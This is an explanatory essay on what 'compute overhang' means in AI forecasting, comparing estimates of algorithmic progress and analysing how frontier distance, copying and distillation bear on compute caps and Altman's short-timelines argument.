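# Four uses of the term "compute overhang" and how to test each

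## Where the term came from and how its meanings multiplied

"Compute overhang" is a term from AI forecasting. It loosely refers to computing power that exists, or that developers could quickly make available, but that nobody has yet used to build more capable AI. Writers differ on the more specific meaning. Some mean hardware that could run many copies of an AI system, while others mean room for a much larger project to build one. A fair number use the term to make a point about small laboratories or regulation that doesn't follow from either meaning.

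### Compute, training and running

"Compute" means either the computing work that goes into AI or the hardware that does it. People count the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) and rate the hardware in FLOP per second.

A language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a developer feeds it text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates the compute this takes as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

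Running the finished model, called inference, uses the numbers without changing them. The developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody asks the model a question. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, and describe the inference cost for a single user as extremely low by comparison. So a company with enough hardware to train a large model will usually have enough to run a great many copies of it.

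A developer who wants a better model can use more compute on the same recipe, with more parameters and more text, or improve the recipe. With the same recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes a better recipe in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* as shifting the whole line to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute.

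Algorithmic progress is the speed of that shift, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The name is slightly misleading because "recipe" here includes the training data, and the essay argues that better data accounts for much of the improvement.

For a single improvement, as opposed to a yearly trend, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues define in four steps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²² FLOP and it gets 60% on a test. The developer adds a new technique, keeps the training compute the same, and the score goes up to 70%. Next comes an estimate of what 70% would have cost without the technique; say 5 × 10²² FLOP. Divide the larger number by the smaller and the gain is 5. (Both training runs have to use their compute as efficiently as the old recipe allows, or the comparison flatters the technique.)

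In practice the third step is often guesswork, and Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, frequently settled for a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. Toolformer isn't necessarily better than GPT-3 at other tasks, because a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training compute tends to improve performance generally.

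### How fast methods improve

The most familiar estimate, about 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard bodies of text, and fitted a formula relating the score to model size, data and date. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and leaves out the now extensive work developers do on a model afterwards.

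Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6× a year. Individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so they stitched 38 of them together and placed 179 models on one capability scale. Then they assumed a simple relation:

C = k · log F + b

Capability C rises by the slope k each time training compute F is multiplied by e, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6.

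The estimate of progress depends on k, which is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models, where the recipe stayed fixed while the size varied. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress of about 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20×, because if compute contributes less, better methods must explain more of the observed improvement. Across the three families, estimates of yearly progress range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

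The highest figures come from a study of a different question. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) examined how soon a later model matches an earlier model's score with less compute. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the smallest training run yet to reach that level between 2023 and 2025 and fitted a line through the records. The median fall in the compute needed was 16× a year across levels, and a weighted average gave about 60×.

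| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time to halve | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 8 months | 1/9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks, some post-training | about 6× (1× to 50×) | 4–5 months | 1/36 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months | 1/256 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60× | 2 months | 1/3,600 |

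The 60× figure deserves the least trust of the four. Scher's estimates for individual levels range from about 2× a year to almost 30,000×, and a reader of the post thought that spread showed the method was unreliable. The same reader suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result, but withdrew that objection after Scher reran the numbers without them and got 44× and 16×. Other objections remained, including that newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, and that "reasoning" models do more of their computing at inference, which a count of training compute misses. Still, the reader agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Scher's own overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, which is more cautious than the post's title.

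Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But the follower's compute total leaves out what was used to train the teacher. A catch-up rate of 16× is therefore good evidence of how quickly followers can match a leader, but weak evidence that anyone could have reached the same capability first with little compute.

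A second complication is that some improvements work better at larger scale. Epoch AI reports experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These training runs are tiny by current standards, so applying the trend to frontier models means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, though, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from a few old ideas that become more effective as developers scale up, and an actor with little compute would benefit less from them.

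Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that the usual estimates are too low if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, and too high if those laboratories use little. Estimates also depend on the performance target chosen. An earlier study of image recognition found a 44-fold saving in compute over the best system of 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better methods look less important, and a harder one would have made them look responsible for nearly all the progress.

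Some figures do agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× that Gundlach and colleagues worked out from price declines. Their agreement is weak evidence, because a statistical fit, a guess and a price series don't measure the same quantity. Epoch AI's essay estimates 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and its writer jokes about how easily that guess could change. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year, possibly much more for catch-up".

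### From idle hardware to larger training runs

In its oldest sense, the term referred to hardware for running AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, and *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, explains the idea. Suppose computers keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, but the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time someone writes it, cheap computers will be everywhere. People could copy the new AI across all of them, and AIs might soon outnumber humans. The article gives this as one of two reasons why control could pass suddenly from humans to machines. The other is AI that improves itself.

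The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" similarly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in an argument about takeoff, the speed at which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises the argument as a ratio: intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). An overhang lowers recalcitrance because, for a while, adding more machines is enough to improve the system. The notes object that overhangs of this kind have probably been used up already, and that each can happen only once. They add that newly acquired resources would transform a project of nine men in a basement, but would hardly transform one on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

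*Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives the clearest version of this older sense. There is a hardware overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, so the first such system is almost immediately joined by many others. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare and expensive for a time.

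A small change in wording gave the term a different meaning. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its main example is about production planning rather than copying minds. Computers solved one planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000. Here the overhang consists of undiscovered methods that existing hardware could run. The page also lists nineteen forum posts under the heading, from 2020 to 2025, on subjects as different as how well chess programs play on old computers and Sam Altman's plans for making chips.

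The later sense of the term concerns training. Once developers had methods that improved predictably with more compute, they could ask how much larger the next training run might be than the last. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer could manage 10²⁶ within a few months, given the will and permission, the scale-up room is tenfold. This room depends on budgets, chips and law, and it can exist whether or not the resulting system would be cheap to copy. This sense also underlies the worry that progress would be faster after a limit on training runs ended than if there had been no limit.

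### The proposal to drop the term

In March 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that people avoid the term or define it each time they used it. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), he wrote that "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" had no consensus definition, and that researchers had recently been using several. He had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant. Their answers differed, and the most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. An informal poll of friends is weak evidence about the field, though these friends had presumably heard the term before. If people kept the term, he thought the best candidate for an official meaning was scale-up room, which is how much developers could enlarge the biggest training runs at short notice.

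He thought his friends' most common answer was useless as a concept. When a reader asked why, he replied that how much hardware is "sufficient" depends on the methods. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would do, so the claim that enough exists is close to trivially true and has no practical consequences. A claim about hardware is informative only relative to a given level of algorithmic progress. He added that the world's total stock of chips is the wrong quantity anyway, because forecasts and decisions depend on how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted to.

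The argument works against the reading "enough hardware exists, given the best methods that could ever exist". It works less well against a middle reading that another commenter put forward, that researchers may be only one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) with far less compute than the largest training runs to date. That claim isn't trivial, because it could be false and a government that believed it would act differently. The commenter conceded that even someone who knew every possible design for AGI would not know how long researchers would take to find the right one. The concept is therefore still fuzzy, and estimates of the overhang need wide margins, but they are still worth making.

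The same discussion produced a distinction between overhang before AGI and overhang after it. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that somebody could find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable at short notice. Current methods, with obvious adjustments, might already reach AGI with less than a Manhattan Project's worth of scaling. Or they might fall short, but somebody could realistically find an important insight that would let everyone reach AGI with that much scaling.

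A post-AGI overhang could arise because the first AGI will probably use its compute badly, and AI-assisted research could then find much better designs. The commenter first described this overhang as a gap in compute, but corrected the description after Stein-Perlman asked what the gap was between. The corrected definition compares the intelligence of the first AGI with the intelligence a better design would get from the same amount of compute used to build it. The commenter thought that, under this definition, an earlier AGI means a smaller overhang, which might be what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had meant by the term.

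A further reply to Stein-Perlman welcomed the attempt to expose the confusion and listed seven things for which its writer personally used "compute overhang". Four of them concern who can make progress and whether anybody else can notice or prevent it:

- Actors far from the compute frontier, meaning the compute available to the best-supplied developers, make breakthroughs. The writer contrasts a world in which only the top 100 laboratories can do this with one in which "a couple hackers in a garage" can.
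- Research so far has missed low-hanging fruit, improvements that would be cheap to find. The likelihood of this depends on optimisation pressure, the amount and variety of effort that people have already put into looking.
- Progress is hard for outsiders to see and interpret correctly. The writer's word is legibility, and in a high-overhang world small, illegible laboratories can get a long way.
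- Compute controls, meaning rules or agreements that limit, track or redirect AI compute, would or would not change the course of AI research.

One of these can be true while another is false. Two hackers might make a breakthrough far from the frontier and publish it the same week, so it would not be illegible. Researchers might also have overlooked a cheap improvement that helps only at the largest scale, as the Transformer experiments suggest some improvements do, in which case the gains would go to the biggest companies.

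The remaining three items are closer to economics. One is the prospect that developers will quickly cut the compute needed for an important capability once they have reached it. Another is how much less profitable AI is than the most profitable use of an extra unit of compute, and what would change if AI became the most profitable use. The last is the gap between the compute needed to build an advanced system and the compute needed to run one. The writer thought there were probably others.

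## Working out which use a claim relies on

People who say there is a compute overhang usually leave out half of a comparison. Asking five questions will normally reveal the missing half and which of the four uses they mean: small actors making breakthroughs, research having missed easy improvements, progress going unseen, or compute controls making little difference.

### Five questions to ask

1. Whose compute is the speaker talking about? It might be the leading company's, or that of a laboratory with a few dozen chips, or the whole world's. A figure for the whole world rarely helps with any of the four uses until the speaker names somebody who could get hold of the chips.

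2. What is the speaker comparing it with? An overhang is a gap, so it needs two ends. Compare a company's largest training run with the largest it could manage in six months, and the result is scale-up room. Compare a small laboratory's compute with the leader's, and it is frontier distance. Compare the hardware that trains a model with the hardware that runs it, and it is a hardware overhang. A reader of the AI Impacts blog guessed that about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) trained GPT-4 and that about 8 could run it, which would let the training cluster run some 1,250 copies. That number says nothing about how much larger the next training run could be.

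3. What would somebody have to discover? Perhaps nothing, if the developer needs only money, chips and permission. If the speaker is counting on an insight that nobody has had yet, the claim is about low-hanging fruit, and the speaker should have some reason to think that the insight is cheap to find and that people haven't already looked for it.

4. Who would notice, and how soon? A rival might recognise an advance that a regulator would miss, and a regulator who finds out a year late may as well not have found out. Hadshar and Lintz's *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) points out that AI development currently takes so much compute that it's obvious who is doing it. Over a long enough period, that might stop being true.

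5. What decision hangs on the answer? *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post that its author wrote in August 2023 but published only later, separates several arguments that people make against pausing AI development. Some think a pause would do more harm than good, because progress would rebound afterwards. Others think only that the rebound would make a pause less useful than it looks. A modest rebound is enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs a rebound so fast that safety researchers end up with less useful time than they would have had without the pause.

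The table gives a quantity for each use. A higher value means a larger overhang in every row except the last, which is reversed because people tend to say the overhang is high when they expect a control to cause little delay.

| Use | Quantity and unit | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it | What follows for policy if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small actors make breakthroughs | Greatest frontier distance from which an actor can get there first (a ratio) | Original advances by groups with little compute | Small groups only copy or distil what leaders have already done | Rules that cover only the largest developers miss some of the actors that matter |
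| Research has missed easy improvements | Compute-equivalent gain from improvements that would be cheap to find (a factor) | Simple, neglected ideas that turn out to save a lot of compute | Long and varied searches that find little | Fixed compute thresholds go out of date quickly |
| Progress goes unseen | Time between an advance and outsiders understanding it (months) | Advances that surprise well-informed outsiders | Outside estimates that later disclosures confirm | Reporting duties and inspections become more valuable |
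| Controls change the course of AI | Delay in reaching a given capability (months or years) | Developers who stop at a limit and find no way round it | Developers who reach the same capability below the limit, or get chips elsewhere | Compute controls can buy time |

### A sample claim

Take the sentence "a cap on training compute would fail because there is a compute overhang". To make it concrete, suppose that a government limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the capability it worries about takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Somebody who says the sentence could be making any of these claims:

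- An actor with little compute could make the breakthrough while staying under the cap.
- Methods that would cut the cost tenfold are cheap to find, and nobody has found them.
- The government wouldn't see the work, or wouldn't understand it, in time to respond.
- The cap would therefore delay the capability very little.
- Lifting the cap would cause a jump in progress.

Each needs its own evidence. If methods improve by 3× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training, developers would need about two years to make the tenfold saving that gets the capability under the cap. At 16× a year, Scher's median for catch-up, they would need about ten months. But a cap that works would leave followers no leader to copy, so the slower rate is probably the better starting point, though neither study looked at a world with a cap.

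The claim about small actors depends less on missed improvements than one might think. A small laboratory could get under the cap without any new insight by distilling a model that a large company trained before the cap existed. A breakthrough under the cap also doesn't automatically defeat the policy, because officials can lower the limit if they see and understand it. The argument therefore often depends more than the speaker realises on the claim that the work would go unseen.

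The claims about little delay and a later jump also conflict. If the cap holds nothing back, there is no suppressed progress to recover when it ends. A speaker can hold both claims only by saying which period each refers to. For example, the cap might delay the capability by three years while it lasts, and a rebound might then recover all but six months of that. "The cap would change little" would then be wrong about the years under the cap but roughly right about the whole period.

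### Why a high overhang can support opposite conclusions

If the cap stays at 10²⁵ FLOP and the leading company could train a model with 10²⁷ within a year, its scale-up room is at least a hundredfold, and many people would call that a high overhang. But the cap is now preventing a great deal, because compute matters and the company wants more of it than the law allows.

If an undiscovered method would instead produce the dangerous capability with 10²⁴ FLOP, people would also call that a high overhang, but the cap would permit ten times the compute needed. Compute would matter less in this case, so capping it would be less effective. Someone who cites room to scale up as the reason a cap would fail has the argument backwards, unless they mean what happens after the cap ends.

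Three of the four uses (capable small actors, missed improvements and unseen progress) describe possible causes of the fourth, a weak control. None of them guarantees it. Suppose researchers have missed a dozen improvements, and each would take a few hundred medium-sized training runs to find, which is cheap for a large company. A small laboratory would be unlikely to find them, even though there are many. A cap on the size of single runs wouldn't interfere with the search, because every run is medium-sized, but a limit on a company's total compute would.

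A control can also be weak for reasons unrelated to the first three uses, such as smuggled chips or data centres in a country that didn't sign the agreement. If a government blames better methods when the cause is smuggling, it will lower its threshold, which won't stop the smuggling.

### Altman's argument for short timelines

The best-known argument from overhang is Sam Altman's. In a February 2023 essay for OpenAI, he sorted possible futures by how soon AGI arrives (the timeline) and how fast takeoff is once it does. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quotes one of his reasons, which was that short timelines seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Another was that developers would find it easier to coordinate.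 He repeated the view that year to the podcaster Lex Fridman, and The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* records him adding that OpenAI weighted its decisions towards that kind of world.

What he was comparing with what is unclear, and readers in the LessWrong discussion came up with several answers.

If he meant scale-up room, the argument seems to support the opposite conclusion. One reader pointed out that developers could still increase their compute a lot over the next few years, so if AGI arrived very soon, much of that room would still be unused.

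He may have meant a hardware overhang. Another reader was fairly sure of this and gave an example. If researchers put off work on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that the result would run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader agreed that this made sense but found the wording confusing, because "ten years to AGI" covers two very different histories. Researchers might work for ten years because the problem takes that long, or they might stop for ten years and then solve it almost at once, and cheap hardware piles up unused only in the second case.

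A weaker version of the claim holds even if they carry on. The AI Impacts reader's rule of thumb was that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine, but the compute needed to run it by only three. By that rule, a training run with 100 times the compute produces a model that takes ten times as much compute to run, and a cluster big enough to do the training in the same time could run ten times as many copies of it. So if early AGI means a smaller training run, fewer copies could run on the first day.

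The first reader offered a third possibility, that AGI still requires one or a few big insights. The longer people take to find them, the more hardware will be available when they do. This supports Altman only if progress in methods comes in large jumps, and the reader had the impression that many people doubted that.

Finally, he may have meant post-AGI overhang, the room left to improve on the first AGI's design. But an earlier AGI needn't make that room smaller. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so developers can shrink one kind of overhang only by enlarging another. Say takeoff starts at a level that takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. Developers could get there soon with 10²⁸ FLOP, or later with 10²⁶ FLOP and methods a hundred times more efficient. The early route uses up more of the hardware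 but leaves the hundredfold improvement for the new AGI to find. In the model, this unfound efficiency is the largest overhang and the one that AI uses up fastest. The model also implies that, when timelines are short, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster. It is only an illustration, but it shows that Altman's conclusion can fail even on the reading that seemed to support it most.

Hadshar and Lintz didn't fully accept the argument but tried to state it as strongly as they could. They concede that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes, because more laboratories will join the race and because a chip breakthrough, a surge in funding or the end of a moratorium could suddenly increase the compute available. It could then be worth giving up some time now to gain more time during takeoff, when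 researchers can study very powerful systems directly.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a month of takeoff is worth compared with a month now. One reader of their post guessed that a pause gains about six months at today's level of capability and loses about three months later on. A pause would then be worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader thought it was worth ten, at least for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). At that rate, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty. Nobody has measured the time gained and lost or the relative value of a month, so we can't conclude much from this argument alone.

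Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would be suicidal, reject the whole idea. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might invent much better algorithms and chips, and that thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. And if compute is scarce because of training, the hardware can run copies of the AI as soon as training ends. These are good objections to the claim that using up the hardware guarantees a gradual takeoff, but they are less decisive against the claim that it would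 help a bit.

They also call the argument an excuse, and say Altman showed it was hollow when he "rushed to build dramatically more computing hardware". The journalist Garrison Lovely had already made this charge in *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* (2024), after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money, but thought that even seeking it was hard to reconcile with a worry about overhang. He later commented that the article had aged well, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

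A commenter on Lovely's article explained why chips matter to the argument. If every human hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later and takeoff would be exactly as fast as before. So delay does no harm in itself, and the argument works only if some particular thing is holding AI back and would accumulate during a delay. People who share Altman's view mostly think that thing is chips. If so, they should strongly oppose making many more of them.

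Altman has a defence if he was worried about chips piling up while research stalled. Chips that go straight into AI work don't pile up, and another commenter, who works on AI chips, argued that developers would learn about dangers gradually as each new cluster came into use. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman saying that all the data centres OpenAI was building still wouldn't be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. This defence doesn't work if he was worried about a hardware overhang, because a chip that is answering questions today can later run copies of a much more capable model. A large stock of chips can therefore become a hardware overhang even if every chip is in use.

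In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, so the essay was not simply a case against compute controls. If such a limit is tighter than what developers could afford, it creates room to scale up when it ends. For example, if affordable compute quadruples every year and the agreement lets training compute double, developers could scale up eightfold as soon as the agreement ends after three years. Altman may have thought this was worth accepting close to AGI but not before, which would fit with his wanting to move quickly in 2023.

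## Measuring how far behind an actor with less compute will be

Whether small actors can make breakthroughs depends partly on how much less compute they have than the leader. Frontier distance, R, is the compute of the best-supplied developer divided by that of the smaller actor, so a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute has an R of 10. With R and an estimate of algorithmic progress, we can roughly predict how long after the leader the smaller actor will reach the same capability.

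### Choosing which compute to compare

Dividing one developer's compute by another's requires choosing which measure of compute to use. The obvious candidates are each developer's largest training run, its total compute budget for the year, and the part of that budget used for experiments.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. It puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million respectively when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. These figures give three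 frontier distances for each company.

| OpenAI's spending divided by the follower's | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute | 35 | 23 |
| Final training runs only | 15 | 18 |
| Experiments and other R&D | 41 | 24 |

MiniMax is further from the frontier than Z.ai by total R&D compute, but closer by final training runs. The ratio of 15 for final runs is uncertain, because about 40% of MiniMax's training compute went into a single video model. Without its video models, the share of MiniMax's compute spent on final runs falls to about 12%, and the ratio rises to about 28. These ratios are probably too low, because OpenAI's figure is for 2024 while MiniMax's runs to September 2025, by which time OpenAI was presumably spending more. They also compare dollars spent rather than computation done, and chips tend to sit idle more during research than during a final run.

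The right measure depends on whether the actor already knows the training recipe. If it does, the measure should be whether it has enough compute for one large training run. Compute for experiments matters more when the actor still has to find the recipe, so it is usually the better measure for claims about breakthroughs.

The largest training run can also be a bad guide to where the frontier is. In the data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took only 6.6 × 10²⁵, though both numbers are speculative. Yet GPT-5 scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its frontier distance is 86 if Grok 4 is the frontier and 11 if GPT-5 is. The second number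 is more useful, because a developer doesn't need Grok 4's compute to match its capability.

### Turning the gap into a delay

Suppose the leader first reaches a capability with a training run of F FLOP. An actor at frontier distance R can afford only F/R. If better methods divide the compute needed by g every year, then after t years the capability takes F/gᵗ. The actor can afford it when the two are equal:

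F / gᵗ = F / R, so gᵗ = R, and t = ln R / ln g

For R = 10 and methods that improve by 3× a year, that is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

| Frontier distance | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 6× a year | Delay at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.56 years |
| 35 | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 0.87 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithms of R and g, increasing the gap R from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the delay. Raising g from 3× to 60× cuts it by almost three quarters. An analyst with an hour to work on the problem should therefore probably spend it on g rather than R.

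The 60× column, from Scher's catch-up estimate, applies only to followers who have a leader to copy. For an actor that relies on general improvements in methods, 3× or 6× makes more sense.

The formula treats a better method as equivalent to more compute, an idea researchers call "effective compute". Epoch AI defines this as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, and warns that the definition only works if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods save less at small scale, as the Transformer experiments suggest, small actors will wait longer than the table implies. The formula also assumes that the follower learns about each improvement immediately and trains its model instantly, but a large training run might take three months.

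On the other hand, it keeps the follower's compute fixed, which is usually too pessimistic. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the delay becomes ln R / ln(gh). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. For a company that spends the same amount each year, that makes h about 1.4 and shortens the delay from 2.1 years to 1.6. The paper also cites a finding that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled every six months since 2010. A follower that matched that pace, quadrupling its compute every year, would wait only 11 months.

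### Why reaching yesterday's frontier isn't catching up

After 2.1 years, the follower in the first example can do what the leader could do at the start. But the leader's methods have improved just as much. With its old budget, the leader can now train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, which helps everyone, including the actor with the largest budget.

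Their example has three groups, each of which spends a constant amount: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics. The large investors get a new capability first, then the companies, then the individuals or academics. By the time the companies have it, the large investors may have something more powerful. Heim and Pilz call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work for the Centre for the Governance of AI. If the capability is dangerous, governments have this period to prepare.

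So a government that worries about many people getting a dangerous capability should care about the delay, and may not be reassured much that the leader is still ahead. If it wants to know who will have the best model, it should care more about the remaining gap. However, the analysis is a conceptual model with no measured curves, so it shows that falling costs needn't erode a lead, but not how large the lead will be.

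Followers catch up under some conditions, the simplest of which is a ceiling on performance. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from using more compute, and followers eventually reach the same accuracy. The ceiling can also be practical. If a device has to recognise only a fixed list of spoken commands, a model that understands rarer words is no more useful. Quickly diminishing returns to compute have a similar but weaker effect.

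Leaders can also give up their advantage. A company that publishes its model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training, and one that puts safety ahead of capability may let rivals get closer. But the gap widens if leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret. In some markets, such as algorithmic trading, being slightly better than a rival is worth a great deal, so a follower that gets very close may still earn little.

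Frontier distance matters less for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than GPT-3 did in the same year. An actor with a hundredth of the compute needed to compete in language models may still have enough for work of that kind, some of which could be dangerous.

### Innovating, copying and distilling

The formula leaves out the advantages that followers have. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April essay for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) asked whether these advantages could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Many Chinese companies are in roughly this position. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

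Ho's test is whether a shortcut helps followers more than leaders. If a shortcut halves the compute that everyone needs, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. If it divides only the follower's requirement by d, a gap of R shrinks to R/d.

Followers could overtake the leaders only by innovating faster. Ho doubts that they can, and thinks the leaders probably have the advantage because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

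Copying is more promising. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a small academic team that knew only the broad outlines of its design took about seven months to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold may have used about half the compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹), but it scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one.

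Ho still doubts that copying is worth close to a factor of ten. A follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would still need months to train its own, and the leader would keep making progress during those months. Leaders also read other groups' papers and hire their researchers.

The spending figures give some support to this. If followers can copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax seems to do this, with a share of 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion, since three companies are too few to support one.

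The approach Ho finds most convincing is distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026), a specialist in AI policy, cited a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. (Strictly speaking, distillation originally meant training on the full set of probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, which outsiders usually can't see.)

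How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This difference suggests that distillation needs very little compute to transfer some narrow skills but more to transfer general ability.

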